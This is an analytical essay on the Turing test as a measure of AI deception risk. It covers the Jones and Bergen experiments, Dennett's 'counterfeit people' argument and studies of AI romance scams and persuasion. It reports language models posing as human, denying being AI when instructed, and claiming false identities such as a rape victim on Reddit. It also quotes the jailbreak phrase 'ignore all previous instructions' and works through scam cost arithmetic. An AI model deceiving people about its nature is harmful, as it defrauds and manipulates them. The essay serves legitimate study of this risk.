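# Passing the Turing test as a sign of deception risk rather than of mind

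## What passing the Turing test measures

In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a human through a text conversation. A machine that passes provides evidence about what people can come to believe, whether or not the machine thinks. Some researchers and lawmakers care about the test for this reason. If people cannot tell a program from a stranger online, someone can use it to defraud or manipulate them, even if the program has no mind.

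### Turing's game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss. He began with a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The version that researchers most widely regard as standard is the three-party test, in which the interrogator talks to two hidden witnesses at the same time, one machine and one human, and decides which is the human.

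Turing linked success to intelligence because an interrogator can ask about almost anything people do. Typing hides bodies and voices, which he thought irrelevant. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a sum and a chess problem. He pointed out that nobody can observe another person's thinking. Instead of arguing about it, people keep to "the polite convention that everyone thinks", and a machine that could talk as well as a person would have some claim to the same treatment. He did not mean the game as a definition of thinking, since a machine might think in its own way and still lose because it seemed unlike a person.

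Philosophers disagree about how passing the Turing test relates to thinking. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, distinguishes three readings. Behaviourists hold that thinking is just behaving as a thinker does. On the inductive reading, success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking person's brain. Proudfoot has argued for the third reading, on which a machine thinks if people in the test react to it as a thinker.

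On any of these readings, the machine has to deceive someone. Turing expected that a machine facing an arithmetic question would "deliberately introduce mistakes", because perfect accuracy would give it away. In a 1952 BBC discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, he replaced the single interrogator with a jury, a considerable proportion of whom "must be taken in by the pretence". A machine that refused to lie would lose as soon as someone asked whether it was a machine. Turing used the pretence as a way to test for thought, but on the view discussed here, the test measures the ability to pretend.

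Turing did not specify exactly how to score the test. He forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes, and some commentators take that figure as the pass mark. Others, as Proudfoot notes, ask whether the machine beats chance, or compare it with the man in the original game. The choice matters because a machine can meet the 70 per cent standard by fooling the interrogator in only three games out of ten.

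### ELIZA and the fallible judge

The oldest worry about the test is that people are poor judges. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, breaks the sentence up according to a rule attached to that keyword, and assembles the pieces into a reply. For example, a rule for "I am" could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into a question about how long the user has felt that way, and the program would not need to understand unhappiness to do this.

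Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1966 that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* reports that his secretary, who had watched him build the program over many months, still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Researchers call this readiness to see human qualities in a simple program the ELIZA effect.

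If a few rules can do that, a judge's verdict seems a weak guide to intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* gives the standard reply, which is that ELIZA charmed people who were not on their guard. Turing's interrogator knows that one of the two witnesses is a machine and questions them with that in mind, and a machine has to withstand this questioning over many trials. If the reply is right, ELIZA should do badly against a warned interrogator, and an experiment can check this.

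The objection that judges are gullible is also much weaker when the test is used to assess deception. Gullible judges make the test a faulty measure of intelligence, but their gullibility is part of what it has to measure if the aim is to find out how readily people take a machine for a person.

### The three-party experiments

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the check on ELIZA and a much harder one on large language models, modern programs that learn to produce language from huge amounts of text. They released the work as a preprint in March 2025 and published it in the journal PNAS in May 2026, with a longer experiment added.

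Some earlier studies used a two-party test, in which the interrogator meets a single witness and decides whether it is human. In one of them, interrogators judged OpenAI's GPT-4o to be human 77% of the time. The three-party test should be harder for the machine, because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person and knows that exactly one witness is human, so they can't call both human. In previous three-party tests with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

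Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as human witness. The interrogator saw both conversations side by side on a screen resembling a messaging app and had up to five minutes before choosing which witness was human. The machines' replies arrived after a short delay based on message length, so that their speed would not identify them. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

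The researchers tested the language models with two prompts. In the basic prompt, the researchers told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and that its goal was to convince the interrogator it was human. They also gave it the rules, some recent news and a few facts that the human players would know. The persona prompt added a character to adopt, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers measured each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picked it as the human.

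| Machine witness | Students | Online workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI), persona prompt | 74 of 107 | 111 of 147 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B (Meta), persona prompt | 49 of 108 | 90 of 139 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 14 of 53 | 33 of 70 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 18 of 65 | 32 of 76 | 36% |
| ELIZA | 11 of 60 | 20 of 73 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 9 of 54 | 18 of 71 | 21% |

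In the top row, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 111 games against online workers and 74 against students, for a total of 185 out of 254. The interrogators correctly identified the human in the other 69, or about 27%. If they had flipped coins, they would have been right in about 127.

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing when interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human, meaning that the machine's win rate is not significantly below 50%. This is a null result, which interrogators who click at random would also produce. Including ELIZA helps rule out that explanation, because careless interrogators would have chosen it about half the time too. They chose it in 31 of 133 games, significantly less often than chance in both groups, so they were paying attention and could spot a bad enough machine. This fits the prediction in the reply to the ELIZA objection fairly well, although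 a warned interrogator who still picks a 1960s program almost one time in four is not much of a safeguard.

A null result can also come from having too few games, and ELIZA is less useful for ruling that out. Its poor showing means the experiment could detect a gap of more than twenty points, but it might miss a gap of five or ten. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 45% of its 108 games against students, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 55%, so a real disadvantage is possible. GPT-4.5 with only the basic prompt won 42% of its games against online workers, but because it played just 76, that was not significantly below chance either.

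Jones and Bergen also tested whether any machine won significantly more than half its games, a stricter standard that gives more persuasive evidence. Chance alone would produce 73 or 74 wins in 147 games, give or take about six. GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt won 111 of its 147 games against online workers, and it also won clearly more than half against students. Neither careless clicking nor a shortage of games explains those results, so the case that GPT-4.5 passed is strong. LLaMa met the standard only with the online workers, so the case that it passed depends on who was asking the questions.

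More than five minutes of conversation might expose the machines, so Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games with 205 online workers, each lasting at least fifteen minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used its successor, GPT-5, with the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games (59%), which was on the edge of significance after correction for multiple tests. LLaMa won 84 of 151 (56%) and ELIZA 16 of 95 (17%). LLaMa was the only language model in both experiments, and its win rate with online workers fell from 65% in the five-minute games to 56%, a drop small enough to be chance. But interrogators in the five-minute games also did better against LLaMa the longer they talked, so more time may help a little, though not enough to bring either language model's win rate below half.

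These results don't show how well an expert, or someone with money at stake, would do. The interrogators were laypeople who got no feedback between rounds and no practice in spotting machines. Jones and Bergen suggest experiments that change each of these conditions, as well as experiments with conversations lasting hours. They did check whether familiarity helps, and found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who would guess right.

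### What the interrogators went by

In 61% of the five-minute games, interrogators made small talk about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and in half they probed for opinions, feelings or humour. Only 12% of games included questions of knowledge or reasoning, though Turing had imagined interrogators asking about sonnets and chess. Interrogators most often explained their choices by citing style (27%), for instance that a witness "had a typo", or the flow of the conversation (23%). Some could give no reason beyond a feeling.

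Interrogators rarely used the approaches associated with the most accurate verdicts. These were typing something strange, such as nonsense words, or trying a "jailbreak", a message like "ignore all previous instructions" that people use to make a model drop its assigned role. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who thought of these tricks may simply have been better interrogators. Questions about the weather or human experience were among the least useful, which is partly explained by the enormous quantity of human writing on these subjects that models learn from.

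Interrogators were more often right when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something that any AI should know. To pass, a language model has to fake gaps in its knowledge of nearly every subject, much as Turing's machine had to fake errors in arithmetic.

Some interrogators judged ELIZA human because it seemed sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude. They were comparing it with their own idea of an AI, which by 2025 was something polite and helpful. The same process may explain how GPT-4.5 could beat real people at seeming human. A machine wins when it fits the interrogator's idea of a person better than the actual person does, or fits their idea of an AI less well. The result could change as those ideas change, even if the machine stays the same.

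Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness more directly than it measures intelligence. In 1950, intelligence was the obvious thing machines lacked, so a test of humanlikeness could be taken for a test of intelligence. Computers now outdo most people at arithmetic and chess, so interrogators look for other differences. Jones and Bergen also describe the test as a measure of substitutability, meaning whether a system can take a real person's place in a conversation without the other party noticing. Most narrowly, the test measures the ability to make people falsely believe they are talking to a human being. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called systems with this ability "counterfeit people".

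### Who does the deceiving

One objection is that the person who wrote the persona prompt, rather than the model, may have deceived the interrogators, using the model as a forger uses a pen. Someone at the university worked out how a convincing witness would sound and wrote it down, and the model followed those instructions.

The objection has some support. GPT-4.5 was judged human 73% of the time with the persona and 36% without it, although the basic prompt still stated the goal and gave useful background. The researchers had also chosen this persona after testing five prompts on seven models. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen concedes that the models have the ability to appear human but "maybe not as much the ability to figure out what it would take".

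Jones and Bergen answer that every AI system needs instructions of some kind. ELIZA's behaviour comes entirely from rules a person wrote, and a language model with no prompt would fail simply because it would identify itself as an AI. Developers could also train a model to behave the same way without a prompt, and it would be strange if that changed the verdict. Jones and Bergen reply to the related charge that slang and lower-case letters are mere tricks by arguing that tricks alone cannot win, because the machine has to seem more human than a real person in the same game.

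That last reply seems too quick. Slang might well be enough to beat a person who writes stiffly, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. Their first reply is better, but it shows only that the model and the prompt pass together, which the objector can accept. The comparison with a pen fails because the model wrote every line of its side of the conversation. The prompt described a character but contained no dialogue, and the model had to answer a stranger's questions without human help, for fifteen minutes in the later games.

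The division of labour between the prompt writer and the model hardly matters for misuse, because the person who wants to deceive writes the prompt. A fraudster already knows what sort of character the scheme needs. They can try out several, as the researchers did, and run the best one in any number of conversations at once, though fooling someone in a chat with nothing at stake is still quite different from defrauding them. The division matters more for the risk that a model might pass itself off as human without being asked. These experiments offer little evidence on that, because every language model in them was instructed to convince the interrogator that it was human.

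## Counterfeit people: the argument and its critics

In *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), a short essay for The Atlantic, Dennett called AI systems that pass as human "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted governments to outlaw them. He saw a "terrible irony" in their origin, because Turing had proposed his game as a benchmark for thinking and an industry had grown up around fooling people. Dennett objects to the deception and hardly discusses whether the machines think.

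### The argument step by step

The essay packs a lot into little space, but a fair reconstruction has five steps:

1. Anyone can now use AI to make fakes that pass for people in many digital settings.
2. People treat whatever talks sensibly with them as a person, and even experts can hardly help it.
3. Whoever controls the fakes can therefore steer what people pay attention to and believe.
4. As this happens, people lose trust in one another, and citizens can no longer give informed consent to the way they are governed.
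5. The law should therefore forbid making counterfeit people and passing them on, with severe penalties for both.

Dennett offered no experiment to support the opening claim, and the evidence for it probably didn't exist in May 2023. The results for GPT-4.5 have since supported it, at least for short text chats. He may also have had a personal reason for alarm. In *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?*, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, John Danaher points to DigiDan, a chatbot that Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel trained on Dennett's own writings. They put ten philosophical questions to DigiDan and to Dennett, then asked experts on his work to tell the answers apart. The experts did better than chance, but sometimes mistook the chatbot's answers for Dennett's.

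The claim about human nature rests on what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating something as having beliefs and desires because doing so predicts its behaviour well. People take this stance towards each other all day, and towards a chess program when they think it "wants" to protect its queen. Dennett thought the habit "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". That may be true, but nobody who talks about a chess program this way supposes that it is human. The argument depends on the false belief that a machine is human, which is what the Turing test measures. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, adds that people have often failed to see even other human beings as persons and have treated them as things. He thinks Dennett must mean, more narrowly, that companies design these systems so that users will automatically treat them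 as persons.

Dennett also expected counterfeit people to exploit fears and persuade people to accept policies that would make them even easier to manipulate, or to wear them down until they stopped paying attention. He warned that, unlike nuclear bombs, "these weapons can reproduce", with the most successful fakes multiplying as organisms do. His argument doesn't depend on reproduction, because one company or government with a good model and many accounts would already have much of the power he describes.

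Schliesser rejects Dennett's premise that democracy depends on informed consent. In his view, large democracies have never run on it, and they get by because parties, the press, interest groups and officials make up for what voters don't know. He is probably right about voters, but those institutions also need to know who is a person. A politician who gauges public feeling from ten thousand messages will be badly wrong if one operator sent them all. Dennett could therefore use a weaker premise, that democracy needs some way of telling how many citizens hold a view.

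### Forged money

Dennett compares counterfeit people to forged banknotes to describe a harm that extends beyond whoever is left holding the forgery. Once forgeries are common, people hesitate over genuine notes too. Similarly, people who know that counterfeit people exist will start to doubt real ones, and Dennett imagines friends and relatives who "probe you with gotcha questions" in every online conversation. This harm can occur even when the fakes fool nobody, as when someone ignores a real stranger's message because so many others come from machines.

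The comparison to forgery also helps explain why Dennett wanted a criminal law, since prosecutors can charge forgers without waiting for someone to prove a loss. *Unsettled Law* (2024) describes how chatbots posing as doctors, teachers or friends could slow society down "even if there is no single, concrete harm", and raises the question of whether tort law, under which injured people sue for damages, should cover this.

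Schliesser doubts the history behind the comparison. He argues that forgery mainly hurt the sovereign, whose power depended on controlling the currency, and that forged money could even help trade when coins were scarce. Parliaments abolished the death penalty for forgery in the nineteenth century, and he suspects they had noticed that a large society can tolerate some of it. In a comment on Schliesser's post, Tim Worstall distinguishes two kinds of forger. One passes off base metal as gold, which destroys confidence in coins. The other strikes real gold coins outside the royal mint, which deprives the king of his fee but leaves the holder with good metal. Dennett's argument relies on the first kind, and Worstall accepts that this kind does undermine trust. The history therefore weakens the case for Dennett's penalties more than it weakens his worry about trust.

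### Watermarks, liability and prison

Dennett modelled his remedies on the defences against forgery. Many banknotes carry the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings that makes scanners and copiers stop copying. He wanted AI companies to build a comparable watermark into their systems' output. He also wanted the makers of phones, computers and televisions to install software that would detect the watermark and warn the user. Anyone who disabled a watermark, or passed on material stripped of one, would face "horrific penalties".

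Dennett favoured making AI companies strictly liable for any misuse of their products, so nobody would have to prove negligence or bad intent. He expected the companies' insurers to keep them careful. He opposed the death penalty but said it would be "reassuring" if executives and technicians risked life in prison, on top of billions in restitution. He also quotes with approval the historian Yuval Noah Harari's demand for mandatory disclosure. Fortune's *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail for letting AI bots* (2023) reports that Harari, too, compared fake people to fake money, at a United Nations summit that July.

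The watermark looks like the weakest of these proposals, at least for text. A forger has to reproduce a banknote's whole design, whereas anyone can retype a chat message. Dennett conceded that the banknote system is not foolproof and relied on its being hard to defeat, but defeating a watermark on a few lines of text seems very easy. Schliesser worries about the opposite failure, in which fear of deception leads governments to build a "surveillance society". He still wants careful regulation, and notes that people already put up with passwords, two-factor verification and identity cards.

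### Earlier versions of the rule

The demand that machines should not pass as human is older than Dennett's essay. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) lists as a design principle for robots that "their machine nature should be transparent". In *Turing's Red Flag* (2015), the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a law to this effect. He named it after a British act of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of every motor vehicle with a red flag.

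Walsh's law would require designers to make an autonomous system unlikely to be mistaken for anything else, and would require the system to identify itself at the start of any interaction, even with another machine. He thought Apple's assistant Siri already came close to breaching it, because when he asked whether it was a computer it would "neither confirm nor deny" its "existential status". He admitted that the pretence might be useful in interactive fiction or, more controversially, in companions for the elderly, and that his law would cause problems for anyone running a Turing test. He also allowed that society might repeal the law once AI became familiar.

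The legal scholar Frank Pasquale was arguing for a similar rule by May 2019. The Jakarta Post's *New laws of robotics needed to tackle AI* (2019) reports his example of Duplex, a Google assistant that would phone to confirm hotel reservations without telling people they were talking to a computer. In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from his 2020 book, he states the rule as "Robotic systems and AI should not counterfeit humanity".

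Pasquale made the comparison with money before Dennett did, in an interview with Lawrence Joseph about the book, but he emphasised a different effect. He expected human relationships to lose value if machines could freely mimic people, just as genuine currency loses value when enough forged money circulates. Dennett was more concerned with suspicion. The two effects call for different remedies, because labelling the machines would reduce suspicion but might do little to stop human relationships losing value.

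### Harms with and without a false belief

Jones and Bergen use Dennett's phrase "counterfeit people" to describe three possible effects. Simulated company might displace real social contact, much as social media has. Whoever controls the systems could influence the opinions and behaviour of people who come to rely on that company. Simulated contact might also debase real contact, as forged money debases a currency. Their experiments did not measure any of these effects. Jones and Bergen also say the worst harms are likely to occur where people don't know they are dealing with an AI, which is plausible for some harms but doubtful for others.

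Fraud usually depends on the victim's false belief that the bot is human. In the UC San Diego release, Bergen mentions people who would like to use bots to obtain social security numbers, votes or sales. A bot posing as a bank clerk or a worried relative exploits the trust people place in the human it pretends to be. Faking public opinion also depends on the false belief, because a thousand accounts openly labelled as machines would not look like a popular movement. Pasquale warned Joseph that generated faces and text could equip "armies of social-media accounts" to simulate popular enthusiasm or rage.

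Displacement can happen even when the user knows that the system is an AI. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program and still wanted to be alone with it. A companion app labelled as an AI on every screen can fill evenings that its user would otherwise have spent with friends. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes how designers can foster one-sided emotional bonds and "a false sense of reciprocity". In that case the user wrongly believes that the system cares, and a label saying "AI" may not correct the mistake.

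Making machines identify themselves only partly addresses influence and devaluation. The owner of a companion that identifies itself as a machine can still steer a lonely user, though the owner can less easily pass the advice off as a human friend's. Pasquale objects even to openly robotic "care", since he thinks care is real only if the carer could abandon it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adds that if machines can easily copy the qualities people associate with persons, those qualities may come to seem less special. Disclosure should therefore reduce fraud and faked opinion more than loneliness.

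### Old frauds and intentional systems

The philosopher Tim Sommers objects that the harms Dennett describes predate AI. One commenter on Schliesser's post makes the same point about dating apps, where human fraudsters already manipulate lonely people into sending money. This is true, so existing fraud law covers much of what Dennett feared. But AI makes such fraud cheaper, because a fraudster no longer needs a human impostor for every few conversations. Danaher likewise notes that powerful people could always recruit armies of humans, and that AI offers them "greater control and scalability".

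Danaher nevertheless concludes that the threat to freedom does not come primarily from AI's person-like properties. This conclusion is convincing for manipulation in general, since a news feed can manipulate people without posing as anyone, but much less so for a scam in which the victim sends money because a person seems to be in trouble.

Danaher also suggests that educated people may find counterfeit people so alarming because AI threatens their own status. Several studies found that AI tools helped less skilled workers most, which would erode the advantage of what he calls the "cognitive elite". He presents this explanation as speculation and accepts that it does not refute Dennett's other fears. An argument can be sound whatever prompted someone to make it.

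Sommers's other objection is that Dennett's intentional stance rules out counterfeit people. Dennett held that if treating something as having beliefs predicts its behaviour well enough, it really has beliefs. A chatbot that people could reliably predict in this way would have real beliefs, and it is hard to see what would be counterfeit about it. *The unimagined preposterousness of counterfeit people*, on the blog noeticengines, makes a related objection using philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that match a conscious human in every observable way but lack consciousness. Dennett had long argued that such beings could not exist.

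The best reply to Sommers, made in the comments under Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, is that Dennett was warning about counterfeit people and never held that a person and an intentional system are the same thing. Another comment points out that two systems could be about equally predictable in terms of beliefs and desires while only one was conscious. Danaher also distinguishes persons from intentional systems, and suggests that a person may also need sentience and a sense of self. He adds that treating current AI systems as having beliefs works only in some contexts. He acknowledges that this last point will weaken as the systems improve, but the distinction between persons and intentional systems does not depend on how good they get.

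The zombie objection fails because a machine that passes the Turing test matches a human only in a few minutes of typed conversation, which is far from matching one in every observable way.

### Three cases

A bot with no mind that passes as human is counterfeit, because the people it talks to wrongly believe they are dealing with a human. This suggests that Dennett's argument need not depend on what goes on inside the machine, even if being a person takes more than being an intentional system.

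Now suppose that a conscious AI poses as human. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) includes an argument that some possible AIs would deserve about as much moral consideration as human beings. *Artificial Persons* (2026) goes further and argues that even an AI without sentience could in principle be a person, if it had a sense of justice and a conception of the good. "Counterfeit" sounds wrong for an AI of either sort, since it might be a real person, but it would still be counterfeit in passing as a human being, much as Worstall's gold coin from outside the mint is good metal with a false stamp.

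The deception is therefore the same whether or not the AI has a mind, but a mind would change the case for Dennett's remedies. A ban on creating an AI with a mind would be a ban on creating a kind of person, and *The Full Rights Dilemma* holds that people would owe a genuinely humanlike AI more than they owe human strangers, because they had created it. Such an AI might have a good excuse for hiding what it was, as a refugee might for carrying false papers.

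A chatbot that tells its users it is an AI is not counterfeit, however humanlike it seems. A commenter on Andy Masley's blog agrees but wonders whether Dennett's severe language means he wanted more than transparency. Dennett's essay mostly supports the reading that he did not. He hoped liability would make companies ensure that people "can easily tell when conversing with one of their AI products", which assumes that such products would stay on the market. Harari, in *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?*, likewise welcomes AIs into classrooms and clinics if they identify themselves.

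But a notice works only if people take it in. Someone who misses a line of small print at the start of a chat may believe a human is replying for the next hour. *Unsettled Law* raises the possibility of requiring conspicuous notices with regular reminders, which would at least give that person another chance to find out.

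## What changes when people do not know it is a machine

Mistaking a chatbot for a human does harm only if it changes what the person does. The usual worry is social engineering, which means deceiving people into handing over money, information or access.

Impersonation can mean posing as a human in general or as a particular person, and the Turing test covers only the first. IBTimes UK's *Fake Jon Bon Jovi Used AI Videos to Scam Woman* (2026) describes a Louisiana woman who lost more than $10,000 to a scammer posing as the singer, with months of personalised messages and AI-made videos. She had to believe that Bon Jovi himself was writing to her, not just some human. A model's win rate on the test is weak evidence about that kind of fraud. It is more relevant to scams that use an invented person on a dating app, because the target has no real person to compare them with.

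The argument that passing the Turing test signals a risk of harm has three steps. First, a model that fools judges who know a machine is present will also fool people who don't know. Second, people will trust the model more, or comply with more of its requests, if they believe it is human. Third, software can hold these conversations so cheaply that a fraudster can try them on a huge number of people.

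### Judges who know and people who don't

The test may understate how easily a machine can deceive someone, because Jones and Bergen's interrogators were warned about the machine and had a real person to compare it with. Someone who gets a message from a stranger has neither advantage.

The test result may also overstate the danger. The games were short, with nothing at stake and no way to check who anyone was. The target of a fraud may talk to the other party for weeks, has a reason to be careful once money comes up, and can ask for a video call or consult a friend.

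*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the conditions of a real romance scam. For seven days, 22 volunteers chatted on WhatsApp with two partners, for at least fifteen minutes a day with each. The researchers told them that both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that ran mostly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some participants had moments of doubt, usually because this partner seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. They forgave it even when it forgot a name or introduced itself twice.

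When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. Another explanation is that the announcement created something like a Turing test, because participants now knew that one partner was a machine and could compare it with a person. If so, the agent might well have failed against judges who had been warned, even though it fooled unwarned people for a week. A machine may therefore not need to pass the test to deceive people outside it. But a university had assured these participants that both partners were human, and a scammer's target would not have that assurance.

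A suspicious person can ask whether they are talking to a machine, but the answer may be worthless. Gressel and colleagues instructed three commercial models to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five versions of the question, twenty times per version. None admitted to being an AI. Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues ran a much larger evaluation in *Disclosure By Design* (2026), with 7,000 text cases and 42,000 voice cases. Models often admitted to being an AI under ordinary instructions, but much less often when playing a role, and instructions to conceal it could almost eliminate these admissions.

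### Trust won under a false identity

On the seventh day of the WhatsApp experiment, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46%) installed it for the AI, and about four (18%) did for the human. Participants also reported trusting the AI more (p = 0.007).

These figures compare an AI with a human when participants believed both were human, so they don't show whether the false belief made people more compliant. They show that the AI was better at winning trust, at least compared with these particular humans, who were university recruits with six hours of training. The researchers would have needed another group who knew they were talking to an AI to measure the effect of the false belief. The two partners also recommended different apps, and installing an app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

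Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users award a "delta" to a commenter who shifts their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas. The researchers' draft gave success rates of 17% and 18% for two versions of the AI, against about 3% for human users. Those rates must leave out some comments, since 137 is less than 8% of 1,783. The team dropped its plans to publish.

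The team had no openly labelled AI for comparison. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers explain that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". But the accounts did use readers' false belief that they were human, which a declared machine could not have done. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them, and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. Readers who think a person wrote such a story can take it as testimony, which is different from finding an argument convincing. Passing as human could plausibly increase influence in this way, though this experiment did not measure how much it contributed.

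The discovery also did damage. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, doubted that users would still trust that they were debating people. Dennett had the same worry about suspicion, but on a scale larger than one forum. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the company considered going to court.

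### What an "AI" label changes

Two studies from 2019, before today's language models, suggested that people respond very differently to a machine when they know it is one. Luo and colleagues had chatbots make sales calls to customers, and found that disclosing the chatbot at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which each player could cooperate or cheat. Bots got more cooperation than humans did, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing against a bot.

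More recent experiments have mostly found smaller effects, or none. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some read that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages raised support by nearly ten points out of 100 on average. Messages labelled as AI-written raised it by about one point less than those labelled as human-written, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly three points less to one point more, so a large effect from the label is unlikely.

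Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found much the same in conversation. GPT-4o debated 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief they held, and the researchers introduced it either as an AI or as an "expert". It weakened people's beliefs about equally under either label. But the "expert" label didn't specify a human, and only 45% of the people given that label clearly indicated in writing that they thought they were talking to one. Another 21% suspected an AI.

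In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4 debated COVID-19 conspiracy theories with people who believed them. The researchers told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a human, such as a journalist. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points among those who knew it was an AI and by about 13 among those who thought it was human. The researchers had expected the AI label to work better, since people might worry less about losing face in front of a machine. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral, which may explain part of the gap.

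This is the best evidence here that the false belief itself gives a machine more influence, but the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, which left about 180 in that group. Those who remained may have been easier to persuade in general, although they did not differ from the doubters in age, education or initial belief. If the 87 had shifted by 7 points, like the people who knew, the gap between the groups would have been about 4 points instead of 6. If they had not shifted at all, it would have been under 2.

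In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that labelling a chatbot as an AI made little difference to how much it persuaded people. The chatbot argued for a policy with 1,500 British adults, whose attitudes moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent one. But 98–99% of people in every group, including the unlabelled one, said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI, so the experiment could not test the effect of mistaking a chatbot for a person. It also shows that a model does not pass as human merely because nobody has told people it is a machine, since its style can reveal it.

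Telling people the chatbot's purpose and instructions did reduce the shift, to 6.3 points. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* likewise found that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. So information about a source can matter if it gives people a reason to distrust what the source tells them.

All the recent label experiments measured whether people accept an argument, and an argument can be good whoever makes it. Boissin and colleagues conclude that the facts persuaded people. But in a romance scam, most of the victim's reason for sending money disappears if there is no person on the other end. The finding that labels barely weaken a policy argument is therefore weak evidence that they would barely weaken a scam. The 2019 studies seem closer to fraud, because participants were deciding how to deal with the other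 party. A better test would repeat the WhatsApp experiment but tell some participants from the start which partner was the AI.

### The price of a conversation

When conversations cost less, fraud can be profitable even if a smaller share of the people who mistake the machine for a person go on to pay. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fraudster pays $5 for each conversation and takes $500 from each victim. The fraudster breaks even if 1% of conversations ($5/$500) end in a payment. If software lowers the cost of a conversation to $0.05, the break-even rate drops to 0.01%, or one victim in 10,000 conversations.

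The difference in cost matters most for people whom a human-run scam would leave alone. If one person in a thousand would pay $500, conversations with a thousand people would cost $5,000 with human workers and $50 with software. Gressel and colleagues, who interviewed 145 people from inside scam operations, found that workers drop sceptical or poor targets early because building trust takes a lot of labour. Automation weakens that reason for giving up, so it could produce more victims even if the software were a good deal less persuasive than a person.

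The example counts only the cost of conversation. If accounts, payment channels and other expenses added 45 cents to each conversation, the automated scam would need a success rate of 0.1%, ten times higher than before. It would probably also still need some human labour. In one operation that Gressel and colleagues mapped, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, but senior people handled the stage at which victims hand over large sums.

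In *Cheap Date?*, Francis, Bright and Gallacher (2026) estimated the saving by running romance scams in a simulated online environment. Medium-sized open models, which people can download and run themselves, cut the cost by more than 90% compared with human labour. A 90% cut would bring the $5 conversation down to 50 cents and the break-even rate to 0.1%. Very small models could not run the scam on their own, and the safeguards on the most advanced models worked. The finding about safeguards is more encouraging than the results from Gressel and colleagues, whose commercial models pretended to be human without refusing. Those models were older and only had to be friendly, which looks harmless in any single message.

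Gressel's insiders said cost was the main obstacle to full automation, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model. If the newer estimate is right, that obstacle may be disappearing.

### Scams that don't depend on passing

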